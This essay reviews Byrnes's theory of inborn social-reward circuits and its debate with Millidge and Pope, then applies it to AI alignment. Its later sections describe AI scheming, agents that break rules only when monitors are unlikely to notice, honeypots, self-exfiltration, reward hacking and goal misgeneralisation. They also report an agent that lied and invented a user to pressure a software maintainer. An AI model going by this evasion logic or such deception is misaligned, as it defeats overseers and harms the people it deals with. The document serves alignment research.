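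These protections can't be absolute, or nobody would ever get over a fear. Byrnes gives the example of a small child who is afraid of a stranger but relaxes after a while because nothing bad happens. He supposes that other brainstem circuits detect this and override the fear. How long an unjustified reaction lasts depends on the balance between protection and correction, which nobody has measured. His account of compassion relies on this balance, because believing that an absent friend is suffering is like believing that there is a spider behind the sofa.

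### The compassion / spite circuit

In the shard-theory story of the girl and her sick friend's letter, nothing in the letter triggers her inborn circuits. Byrnes thinks the letter would trigger them, through predictors.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the steering subsystem contains a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". Seeing a face or hearing a voice turns it on without any learning. Over the years, a predictor has learned which of the girl's ideas go with those sights and sounds, including her ideas about this friend. When she sees the friend's name at the bottom of the page, the signal turns on, even though nobody else is in the room.

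The circuit then needs to detect how the friend feels. Byrnes suggests that the signal briefly draws the girl's attention away from the state of her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings can then settle on whatever fits the letter, in this case misery. Another predictor, which learned to recognise displeasure from her own bad moments, responds to this. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as the friend's and not the girl's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It takes a fraction of a second and is involuntary, unlike the lasting and often deliberate state that people usually mean by empathy.

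This second predictor learns only when the girl is paying attention to her own body, so it can't learn that other people's pain doesn't hurt her. Byrnes contrasts it with a predictor that learns from what a person sees. If someone has a bullying boss, the visual predictor learns that the boss's arrival means stress for them, while the predictor for feelings responds when the boss seems stressed. A circuit could use both predictors, but it could respond only to feelings of a kind the steering subsystem already has signals for, such as pain or arousal. The steering subsystem couldn't use the fact that the boss is looking at a saxophone, for example.

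The letter-writer's displeasure produces a negative reward if the girl regards the writer as a friend, and a positive one if she regards the writer as an enemy. Byrnes is unsure what determines this setting, which runs from friend to enemy, but guesses that people move towards "friend" when good things happen around them, for instance if they bring food when one is hungry.

Finally, arousal scales the result up or down. The jolt a person feels on recognising someone reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes feels friendly towards both a neighbour and a boss, but reacts more strongly to the boss's moods. He presents the circuit in diagrams, but a rough formula would be:

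reward = thinking of a person × arousal × friend or enemy × apparent feeling

"Thinking of a person" is 1 or 0, arousal runs from 0 to 1, and the other two run from −1 to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| What the girl has in mind | Thinking of a person | Arousal | Friend or enemy | Apparent feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend is ill | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.50 |
| Her friend feels better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
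| A slight acquaintance is ill | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| A rival is ill | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.28 |
| Her homework | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |

This is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. But it shows how the letter could make the girl want to help. Thinking about the illness gives her a reward of −0.50. If she thinks of visiting and pictures the friend cheering up, the reward rises to 0.36 and credit assignment strengthens the idea of the visit, all before she has done anything that anyone could see.

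### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

When this circuit responds to how a friend seems to feel in general, Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward. The same circuit produces what he calls Approval Reward when the friend is also thinking about the girl, in which case the friend's pleasure or displeasure is about her. Two corresponding rewards for enemies lead people to enjoy an enemy's misfortune and to pick fights.

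Approval Reward arises because the circuit tends to be most active when someone is paying attention to us. When someone turns and makes eye contact with us, they set off our inborn detectors for people while they are thinking about us. After enough of these moments, we come to want others to feel good about us in particular. Byrnes's nine-year-old longed to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes's explanation is that the four-year-old didn't seem important to the older boy, so there was little arousal to multiply the reward.

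The girl's reply to her friend could bring both rewards. She may enjoy the thought of the friend feeling better and of the friend being grateful to her. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they knew about it, since Sympathy Reward alone should only bring them back to where they started. People can also get Approval Reward without an audience, by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes guesses that pride consists of this, and that some people do it 10,000 times a day.

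Byrnes thinks one circuit supplies the reward behind both kindness and the desire for admiration, but doesn't find in everyday life that the kindest people are the ones who most want admiration. Byrnes attributes this to differences in what usually triggers the circuit. Someone who responds strongly to eye contact, but hardly notices a voice across the room, will mostly get reward when other people are thinking about them, and will end up wanting to be liked more than they want others to be well. So even on Byrnes's account, having the circuit doesn't guarantee much compassion.

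### Looking away, and pity for teddy bears

In the table, the girl's reward is zero when she thinks about her homework. If she puts the letter in a drawer and forgets about it, the unpleasant signal stops, just as it would if her friend recovered. Sympathy Reward therefore favours ignoring suffering as well as relieving it.

Byrnes lists several other ways to escape the signal. An observer can stop seeing the sufferer as a person, perhaps by focusing on a deformity instead of the face, or by thinking of them as a kind of machine. The observer can also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really doing fine. Byrnes thinks people are motivated to do these things because each brings relief. Dehumanisation would then result partly from the circuit that produces compassion, and not just from a lack of compassion.

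He finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His suggestions include Approval Reward, since people admire compassion, and anxiety, which can hold a person's attention against their will. Love and a general interest in other people may also play a part. This gap is important because Sympathy Reward encourages people to look away, like the passenger who changed carriages to avoid the sight of a collapsed man. On his account, something else must keep people looking long enough to think of helping.

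The circuit can also fire when it shouldn't. A child may feel sorry for a teddy bear that has lost an eye, because the bear has a face. Byrnes thinks something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. And because the circuit responds to how people seem to feel, it favours making them feel good over giving them what they want. By itself, Sympathy Reward would be a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks most people don't want to do that because Approval Reward discourages it. But someone who wants to relieve a friend's suffering for the friend's sake would presumably care what the friend had agreed to.

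These results match everyday life fairly well, but they don't do much to confirm the theory, because Byrnes already knew about compassion fatigue and teddy bears when he developed it. A reader suggested some tests, including one of Byrnes's belief that nobody sees another person as friend and enemy at the same instant. The reader proposed recording volunteers' brow and cheek muscles while they switched between thinking about a person's admirable and blameworthy sides. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain any result, because nobody would know what the volunteers were thinking or how their expressions related to the hidden setting. That means psychological experiments of this kind can't count in the theory's favour either.

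### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is very sure that the brain is divided into a learning part and an inborn part, and that it has the inborn detectors and the predictors. He is fairly confident that a shift of attention separates one's own feelings from another person's. He calls the specific circuits, including the one for compassion and spite, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

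Byrnes also doesn't know where the main components are. He guesses that the "thinking of a person" signal and the friend-or-enemy setting are somewhere in the middle of the hypothalamus, among hundreds of small groups of cells that scientists have barely studied. Asterisk's article is sympathetic to him, but says that neither the biology nor the algorithms have been worked out in detail, and that testing them would probably take very large brain-mapping projects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks for more experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring. He posted the third version of his preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in May 2026, and he still describes it as a sketch.

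The case for the circuit is therefore mostly that something has to perform its function. One reason Byrnes gives is that he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly alternatives have been sought, and Beren Millidge, who also works on both neuroscience and AI, has proposed one.

### Whether empathy comes free

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that empathy can arise from ordinary reward learning, without a special circuit. The brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn to predict reward in new situations from their similarity to old ones. Its representation of "I am in pain" probably has a lot in common with its representation of "she is in pain", because storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would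 be wasteful. The brain's prediction about its own pain will therefore extend to another person's pain, which will seem bad even if the brain's rewards are entirely selfish.

Millidge predicts from this that people should feel more empathy for those who resemble them and for species closely related to ours, and he says large studies find this. He also predicts that almost all mammals should show some empathy, and that people with psychopathic traits should have wider problems with learning from reward, which he says they do. But Byrnes's circuit could also account for much of this, since people may be quicker to regard those who resemble them as friends.

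Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with an example about food. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta. After the first bite, the child's love of tofu no longer affects whether they like feta. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the baby soon learns the difference because the other person's hug brings the baby no reward.

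A small calculation illustrates the spillover that Millidge describes. Suppose that the thought "I am being hugged" activates one unit for hugging and one for the child herself, while "Ahmed is being hugged" activates the hugging unit and one for Ahmed. The value of a thought is the sum of the strengths of its units. If the child has learned only from her own hugs, which bring a reward of 1, the hugging unit and the unit for herself each have a strength of 0.5. The thought of Ahmed's hug then gets a value of 0.5 from the hugging unit, though it has never brought her any reward.

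If she then learns that Ahmed's hugs bring her nothing, the strengths settle at 1/3 for hugging, 2/3 for herself and −1/3 for Ahmed, so her own hug is worth 1 again and his is worth 0. The two thoughts still share a unit, as Millidge expects, but she no longer has a motive to care about Ahmed's hug. A new person's hug is still worth 1/3 to her. After she has learned the same about eight people, a ninth person's hug is worth only 1/10.

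The calculation assumes that the child gains nothing from other people's happiness. One commenter disputed this, pointing out that a happy parent is more likely to feed a child and that being kind usually benefits a person throughout life. Byrnes answered that people drop habits when these stop being useful. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ban on driving ends at a definite age, while kindness mostly stays useful. But Byrnes is right that someone who is kind only because it benefits them would stop when it didn't, and such kindness isn't compassion.

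In an earlier exchange under Millidge's essay, Byrnes raised the same problem using chocolate. Watching someone else eat it doesn't put any in your own mouth, so the brain should stop predicting a reward. Millidge replied that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. Where empathy persists, he thought, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether it concerns a friend or an enemy and then issues a real reward. That is close to Byrnes's proposal. Byrnes accepts that the overlap between "me" and "her" is real and may be one ingredient of the circuit. The overlap may well arise without a special mechanism, but both think the brain needs one to turn it into a lasting motive.

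### How far Byrnes and Pope disagree

Byrnes's circuit consists of a few signals, such as "thinking of a person" and "displeasure", and some rules for combining them. It doesn't contain the concept of compassion. It also has no representation of illness or friendship, and would work the same way in someone who had never heard of either. Byrnes can therefore agree with Pope that reward circuitry doesn't implement compassion directly, if "directly" means that the circuitry contains the concept. They also agree that the concepts involved are learned, and that reward turns some of them into values. By 2023 Pope had even said that inborn circuits might attach reward to a rough estimate of someone's anger or awe.

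Pope and Byrnes still disagree about what makes people compassionate. In 2022, Pope thought rewards for outward events were enough. Byrnes thinks people become compassionate largely because inborn circuits respond to their thoughts about others, so the human example is little evidence of what behaviourist rewards would do. He expects the behaviourist rewards that AI developers mostly use to produce systems that only pretend to cooperate, and he would like developers to copy something from the human circuits instead. The circuit he proposes is simple enough that this might be feasible, but developers would have to find out how it works, and Pope argued that nothing so specific is necessary.

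They also have different reasons to expect kindness to last. Byrnes holds that a desire survives only while it keeps predicting reward, and that people keep unlearning the desires that don't. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines a supernatural being called Omega, who makes him a series of secret offers. On the first day, a distant alien gets a speck of dust in its eye, and in exchange 100,000 people are spared HIV. By the tenth day, Omega is offering to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. Byrnes would accept the first offer and refuse the last. He thinks a learner with behaviourist rewards would get used to such bargains, since each one brings a reward and nobody finds out. He argues that a person doesn't, because the thought of the aliens dying is itself punishing.

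Pope could reply that someone who already cares about others will turn down the first very bad offer, so they never get the reward for accepting it and can't learn from it. Turner makes the same point about people who never try cocaine. This reply works if the first bad offer is bad enough to recognise. If the offers get worse gradually, a person might accept several before noticing, and each reward would weaken the values that should have made them refuse.

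## The view that paying for good behaviour teaches something else

Byrnes expects little of behaviourist rewards because an overseer can punish only the lies it detects. A negative reward for lying is therefore really a negative reward for getting caught lying. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a learner will come to dislike getting caught rather than lying itself, because it is punished every time it is caught but only some of the times it lies.

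Rewards for kindness have a similar weakness. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes considers a powerful learner that is rewarded when people are happy. He expects it to look for the surest way to make them happy, which might be to drug them by force.

### Breaking a rule and getting caught

Some invented figures make the argument about punishment easier to check. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a reward of 1 if nobody notices and −10 if an overseer does, while following the rule brings 0. If p is the chance of getting caught, breaking the rule pays on average

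(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

| Chance of getting caught | Average reward for breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 20% | −1.20 |

Breaking the rule is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An overseer who raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent makes indiscriminate rule-breaking unprofitable. But 20 per cent may be an average over many occasions, some of which still carry a chance of only 1 per cent. A learner that can recognise those occasions, and breaks the rule only then, gains 0.89 each time on average. Better detection therefore removes indiscriminate rule-breaking before selective rule-breaking.

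The same figures show which motive the rewards would strengthen. Suppose, as in the earlier example about hugs, that the value of a thought is the sum of the strengths of its parts. "I break the rule" has to be worth 1 and "I break the rule and they notice" has to be worth −10, so the strengths settle at 1 for breaking the rule and −11 for their noticing. All of the dislike attaches to their noticing, and breaking the rule stays slightly attractive.

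A learner that couldn't predict who would notice it breaking the rule would have only one strength to adjust. With a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, that strength would settle at −1.2, so the learner would dislike breaking the rule, as its overseers intended. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on how well the learner understands its overseers, and a more capable learner could learn a worse lesson from the same punishments.

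Heavier punishment does not remove the advantage of dishonesty when the overseer cannot tell honest and dishonest answers apart. With a 1 per cent chance of punishment, a penalty of 100 would reduce the average reward for dishonesty to −0.01. But the overseer would wrongly punish honest answers just as often, reducing their average reward to −1, so dishonesty would still be 0.99 ahead.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the same incentive in AI agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations increase reward on average, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them want. Separate training in good conduct may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training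 apart can learn to respect the rules only during the conduct training. Baum also points out that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, and therefore less safe.

Byrnes thinks developers should, as a check, set honeypots, which are traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, but he doesn't expect them to change what a learner wants. He compares the learner to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open, and a bus is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Nobody expects the prisoner to wait in his cell for the police, because his punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to be free.

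But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and a new learner may have no such desire. People also sometimes come to dislike what their parents punished. Byrnes would attribute that largely to human social drives, which respond to thoughts as well as actions, but he admits the essay doesn't explain in detail how those drives prevent the problem. A reader asked whether an imperfect reward for inner states would fail in the same way, since a learner could also fake the signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and said his argument certainly applies to some non-behaviourist rewards, such as the one for curiosity.

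### Whether a learner would get that far

Learners don't find every rewarding strategy, as Turner's example of people who never try cocaine shows. Byrnes grants this and says it means his basic argument isn't airtight. But he thinks undetected rule-breaking is much harder to avoid than cocaine, because dishonesty comes in degrees. A learner rewarded for statements it believes will sooner or later make one it is only 95 per cent sure of and get the same reward, and the next might be one it is 90 per cent sure of. Byrnes also thinks a learner can't acquire a desire to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, and that nobody will catch every violation.

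Small violations are a long way from the scheming that worries Byrnes, in which an AI system secretly copies itself out of the laboratory to gather money and power. He connects the two with the example of a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then sincerely wants to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would have to follow the child everywhere to prevent the wish. The example shows that a desire can extend far beyond the experiences that produced it, but not how often this happens. Many people exaggerate on job applications without wanting to rob their employers. After a reader objected, Byrnes gave less prominence to a passage in which flattery gradually turns into manipulation and then mind control.

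Another reply is that learning may favour simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that learners already pick up exceptions when these help to predict reward. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. He accepts that simplicity could decide which rule is learned if the learner had no evidence either way, but he expects it to have seen that some violations are rewarded. However, a learner that gets a chance to break the rules unnoticed only once in ten thousand tasks has very little practice at the exception, so it might still learn the simpler rule.

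A third possibility is that overseers improve along with the learner. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI systems on human feedback, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that become smarter along with the system being trained. Byrnes wasn't sure what Christiano meant, but took it to involve AI assistants that help people detect misconduct. Byrnes conceded that such assistants might stop a learner from moving very far towards scheming, but argued that they would be imperfect, so the learner would still come to want to avoid getting caught. His question was what the learner would do if it were certain of success.

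A commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also accused Byrnes of assuming that the dishonest system has flawless abilities while the honest ones have weaknesses. Developers could start with trustworthy people and use each trustworthy generation of AI to oversee the next.

The invented figures partly support the commenter, because a 10 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to make rule-breaking not worthwhile. But the chance has to be that high in every kind of situation the learner can recognise, including those where it knows more than its overseers. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

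The commenter also objected that developers base each reward on what the system did over a limited period, so a plan to gain power is rewarded only if it succeeds within that period. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Developers could try to build systems that care only about the near future, but Byrnes expects these to be less capable. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, similarly concludes that three remedies (short-sightedness, imitation of people, and pessimism) all seem to make systems less capable, so competing developers would be tempted to do without them.

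### When a reward mixes means with ends

Even an overseer who sees everything can reward the wrong thing by confusing a means with an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do in a model with only three states. A "common state" gives a reward of 0. A second state is a means to an end and carries a small penalty of −1. The end gives a large reward, M. At each step, the learner chooses whether to stay or move. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. The means leads straight to the end, and from the end the learner always returns to the common state.

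Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 0.97 per step, which is the best the learner can do.

Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the means, because good things usually follow it. Under this reward, the round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. A learner that maximises this reward will stay at the means forever. Under the true reward, it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result in the model.

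Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value function

The value function matters here because it is high wherever good things are likely to follow. With the figures above, the learner gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.02. The general theorem is that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, makes the learner get stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

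This confusion can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy. A common method assumes that people choose based on immediate reward, but they often choose based on what they expect later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, the method can learn the value function and treat it as the reward, so that β is 1.

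Something similar happened in a 2018 study of Atari games, in which a learner had to use a ladder to fetch a key. Its reward function, which came from human judgements, gave it credit for climbing the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward comes from therapists' transcripts, and it gets credit each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the system keeps asking for one-minute efforts and never builds up to a cure. A system that comforts lonely people could go wrong in the same way if it earned reward for every warm conversation and lost users once they made friends.

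The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems. There is also a partial remedy, published in 1999 by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In effect, their method adds reward for each advance and subtracts it when the learner loses ground, so waiting halfway earns nothing extra. But designers have to know which of their rewards are for progress, and a reward learned from people's choices doesn't include that information. A company would presumably notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it, but the system might then treat some other means as an end.

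### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Soares, whose review of alignment plans led to the 2022 exchange, has argued more broadly against expecting training to produce kindness. He considers the hope that any young mind will become kind if it grows up among others who reward it for playing nicely. Some evidence supports this hope. People are fairly good at detecting those who don't really care about them, and psychopathy hasn't spread through the whole population, which suggests caring about others was useful to our ancestors.

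Soares replies that many other dispositions could have been useful in the same way. Kindness presumably helped people form alliances and trust one another, and so raise more children. A reputation for honesty could have done that too, as could a mind that others can easily read or a habit of merging completely with one's allies. A creature that does adopt other people's goals might adopt them only slightly, lose patience quickly, or guard against cheats in ways that humans would find cruel. Soares thinks human kindness depends on many such details. For example, he suggests that empathy may depend on the kind of overlap between "me" and "her" that Millidge describes, which an AI system might lack.

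Soares also expects problems when a system begins to examine its own motives. A system that is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people it can't see might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by dropping the kindness, whereas its makers would want it to extend the kindness to everyone. Reflection can also improve people. Someone who enjoys sneering at outsiders, but has a slight doubt about it, may eventually stop. This adds to Soares's concern, because it shows that a small difference in how someone reflects can lead to a large difference in conduct.

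A list of alternatives doesn't show how likely each one is. Some may be much easier for a particular learner to reach than others, and Soares says that his specific examples are individually implausible and only illustrate a general point. He also starts from what evolution happened to select, and Pope thinks that evidence should count for very little. But the point about alternatives applies to any process that selects for effects, including training in which developers score outward behaviour.

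Language models weaken the case in a different way, because they have already learned detailed ideas of patience, forgiveness and kindness to strangers from human writing and don't have to invent their own. But the same writing describes flattery, hypocrisy and people who are kind only when someone is watching.

### What today's models have done

Developers have trained language models on human ratings for years, and Byrnes agrees that this hasn't produced models that want to escape and organise coups. One reason he gives is that such training is weak. The models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and developers limit how far the ratings can change them. He expects that without that limit, a model would find odd but harmless answers that happen to score well, such as the word "bean" over and over. The ratings also cover short tasks, so they don't reward long-term schemes.

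He is more worried about training on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to dilute the good habits they learned from human writing. He isn't reassured when companies correct obvious lies, because his argument is about misconduct that nobody notices.

In November 2026, Christiano gave a more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published by Forbes Australia, reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described training on human feedback as a temporary measure, because it gives a system an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach it to help people. Christiano said there was a high risk that AI would take over within three years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*,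 Christiano (2026) puts the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He calls any such number a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it.

His main example was a safety test earlier in 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied and invented another user to pressure them. According to the host's introduction to the lectures, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, which is what one would expect from the worked figures.

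The agent may have wanted to complete the challenge rather than get a high score, which would fit Turner's view that models which cheat on programming tests are trying to pass them. This is also compatible with Byrnes's argument, since a system that sincerely wants to write a good scientific paper could still use stolen money and computers to do it. In either case, the agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle, which a compassionate agent would not have done. However, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that five of seven models cheated when their instructions conflicted with a test, in 88 per cent of runs, but none cheated after a single sentence made the priority clear.

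In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes concedes that current models aren't ruthless by default, because their abilities come mostly from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. He doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence, so he expects developers either to replace language models or to change them so that they find their own ways to get results. He thinks both routes lead to ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Byrnes (2026), in *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, still held this view of superintelligence in June.

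A reader objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a system which starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new human writing. To make real discoveries, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks the choice would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what they had learned from people would matter less and less.

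Since then, AI has made discoveries well beyond what people had written. In October 2026, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano said that AI systems had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a month. This counts against Byrnes's low estimate of what language models can do. But if much of the new ability came from reinforcement learning, it also weakens his reason for thinking that his argument doesn't apply to current models. The reader could still be right that these models' goals have stayed human-like, because rewards for correct proofs may improve a model's mathematics without much changing how it treats people.

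## Which motive grows when several earn the same reward

Pope said that compassion "probably" drives the actions that get rewarded. But a girl who comforts her brother while their mother watches may be responding both to his crying and to the prospect of praise. A very small model shows how a reward affects each motive.

### A learner with two motives

Suppose that a learner notices only two things. Let c be 1 if someone is suffering and 0 otherwise, and let o be 1 if someone is watching and 0 otherwise. The learner helps with probability

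p = s(w₁c + w₂o), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function s turns any number into a probability. For example, s(0) is 50 per cent, s(2) is 88 per cent and s(4) is 98 per cent. The weight w₁ measures how strongly suffering moves the learner to help, and w₂ measures how strongly an audience does. Helping earns a reward r, and doing nothing earns 0.

The weights follow the same policy-gradient rule as in the example of the crying playmate, except that the plain reward r takes the place of the prediction error. When the learner helps, the slope in that rule is (1 − p)c for w₁ and (1 − p)o for w₂, so with a learning rate of α,

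change in w₁ = α × r × (1 − p) × c

change in w₂ = α × r × (1 − p) × o

Now suppose that in every training case someone is suffering and someone is watching. Then c and o are both 1, so each reward raises both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same however long training goes on. Real algorithms usually subtract an expected reward, but that affects both weights equally.

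The table follows three learners until their weights add up to 4.

| Weights at the start (w₁, w₂) | Weights after training | Helps when watched | Helps when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 98% | 88% |
| (0, 3) | (0.5, 3.5) | 98% | 62% |
| (3, 0) | (3.5, 0.5) | 98% | 97% |

After training, these learners are indistinguishable in the situations they trained on. They behave differently only when there is no audience, and that difference comes entirely from how they differed before training.

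The learner that began with a liking for audiences became more responsive to suffering, since its unwatched helping rose from 50 to 62 per cent. But it learned less than the learner that started at (0, 0). It already helped 95 per cent of the time when watched, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, its first rewarded act raised each weight by only about 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the other learner. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal came before a shock, and then presented a second signal together with the first. The rats learned little about the second signal, although a shock followed it too.

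How noticeable each cue is also matters. Suppose an audience is twice as prominent as suffering, so o is 2 when someone is watching. Then w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁, and each unit of it adds twice as much to the total, so the audience's contribution grows four times as fast as suffering's. A learner that starts at (0, 0) and trains until the total is 4 ends up with w₁ = 0.8, and helps only 69 per cent of the time when unwatched.

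A large w₁ isn't enough for compassion, because a learner could respond to suffering just to stop the crying. But by the same calculation, if concern for the brother and dislike of his crying are both present every time, reward strengthens both.

### When nobody is watching and helping has a cost

When the learner meets a sufferer and nobody is watching, o is 0, so only w₁, the response to suffering, changes. It grows if helping still brings a reward, perhaps because the sufferer's smile is rewarding in itself, and shrinks if helping burdens the learner and brings no reward.

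Suppose half the cases are watched, with a reward of 1 for helping, and half are unwatched, with a cost of 0.2. Averaged over the times when the learner helps and the times when it doesn't, the push on a weight is proportional to the reward times p(1 − p). For the learner at (2, 2), the pushes are:

- watched: 1 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.018 on each weight
- unwatched: −0.2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = −0.021 on w₁ only

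The response to suffering therefore weakens by 0.003, while the response to an audience strengthens by 0.018. A penalty only a fifth as large as the reward is enough to cause this, because the learner already helps almost every time it is watched and can gain little more by helping in public. If training goes on long enough, w₁ falls below zero. The learner then ignores most of the sufferers it meets alone, but still behaves almost perfectly in public because w₂ has grown enough to compensate.

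In this model, reward can change motives, but only by acting on those already active when it arrives. Pope's crude method can work if concern is strong enough at the start, or if there are enough occasions when only concern earns reward. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would provide many such occasions, since it needs no audience. AI developers have more trouble providing them because every score comes from a grader, so no rewarded case is entirely unwatched.

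### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed the same thing in game-playing programs in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the program starts at the left of each level, has to avoid monsters and pits, and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

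Then the researchers moved the coin. The program still dodged the monsters expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner that behaved well in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had always led to the coin, so pursuing either goal earned the reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

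A program that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a program on 100,000 levels and found that it got a randomly placed coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. That small advantage may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

The remedy was to separate the two goals during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. In the two-motive model, these levels correspond to cases where someone suffers without an audience, with the important difference that reaching the coin still earned a reward.

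When nothing in training separates two goals, which one the learner adopts depends on its own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although no reward had favoured colour over shape. In a game with keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the program collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

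Parts of the same program can learn different things from the same rewards. In CoinRun, the policy learned to move in a particular direction, while the value function learned to associate reward with a particular place. So a reward doesn't necessarily teach a single goal.

These programs had no knowledge before training, so their preference for one goal came from the design of the network and the training algorithm. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about people and their motives, and its thoughts when it is rewarded can vary much more.

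### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether a language model could learn to cheat from answers that were all honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and some tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. When they added an instruction urging it to pass even if it had to do this, it cheated 28 per cent of the time.

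The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, filtered these with another language model, and deleted the two or three remaining answers that cheated by hand. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning the model had written before it. They trained the model to reproduce these answers, but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When the researchers trained it on its honest answers with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

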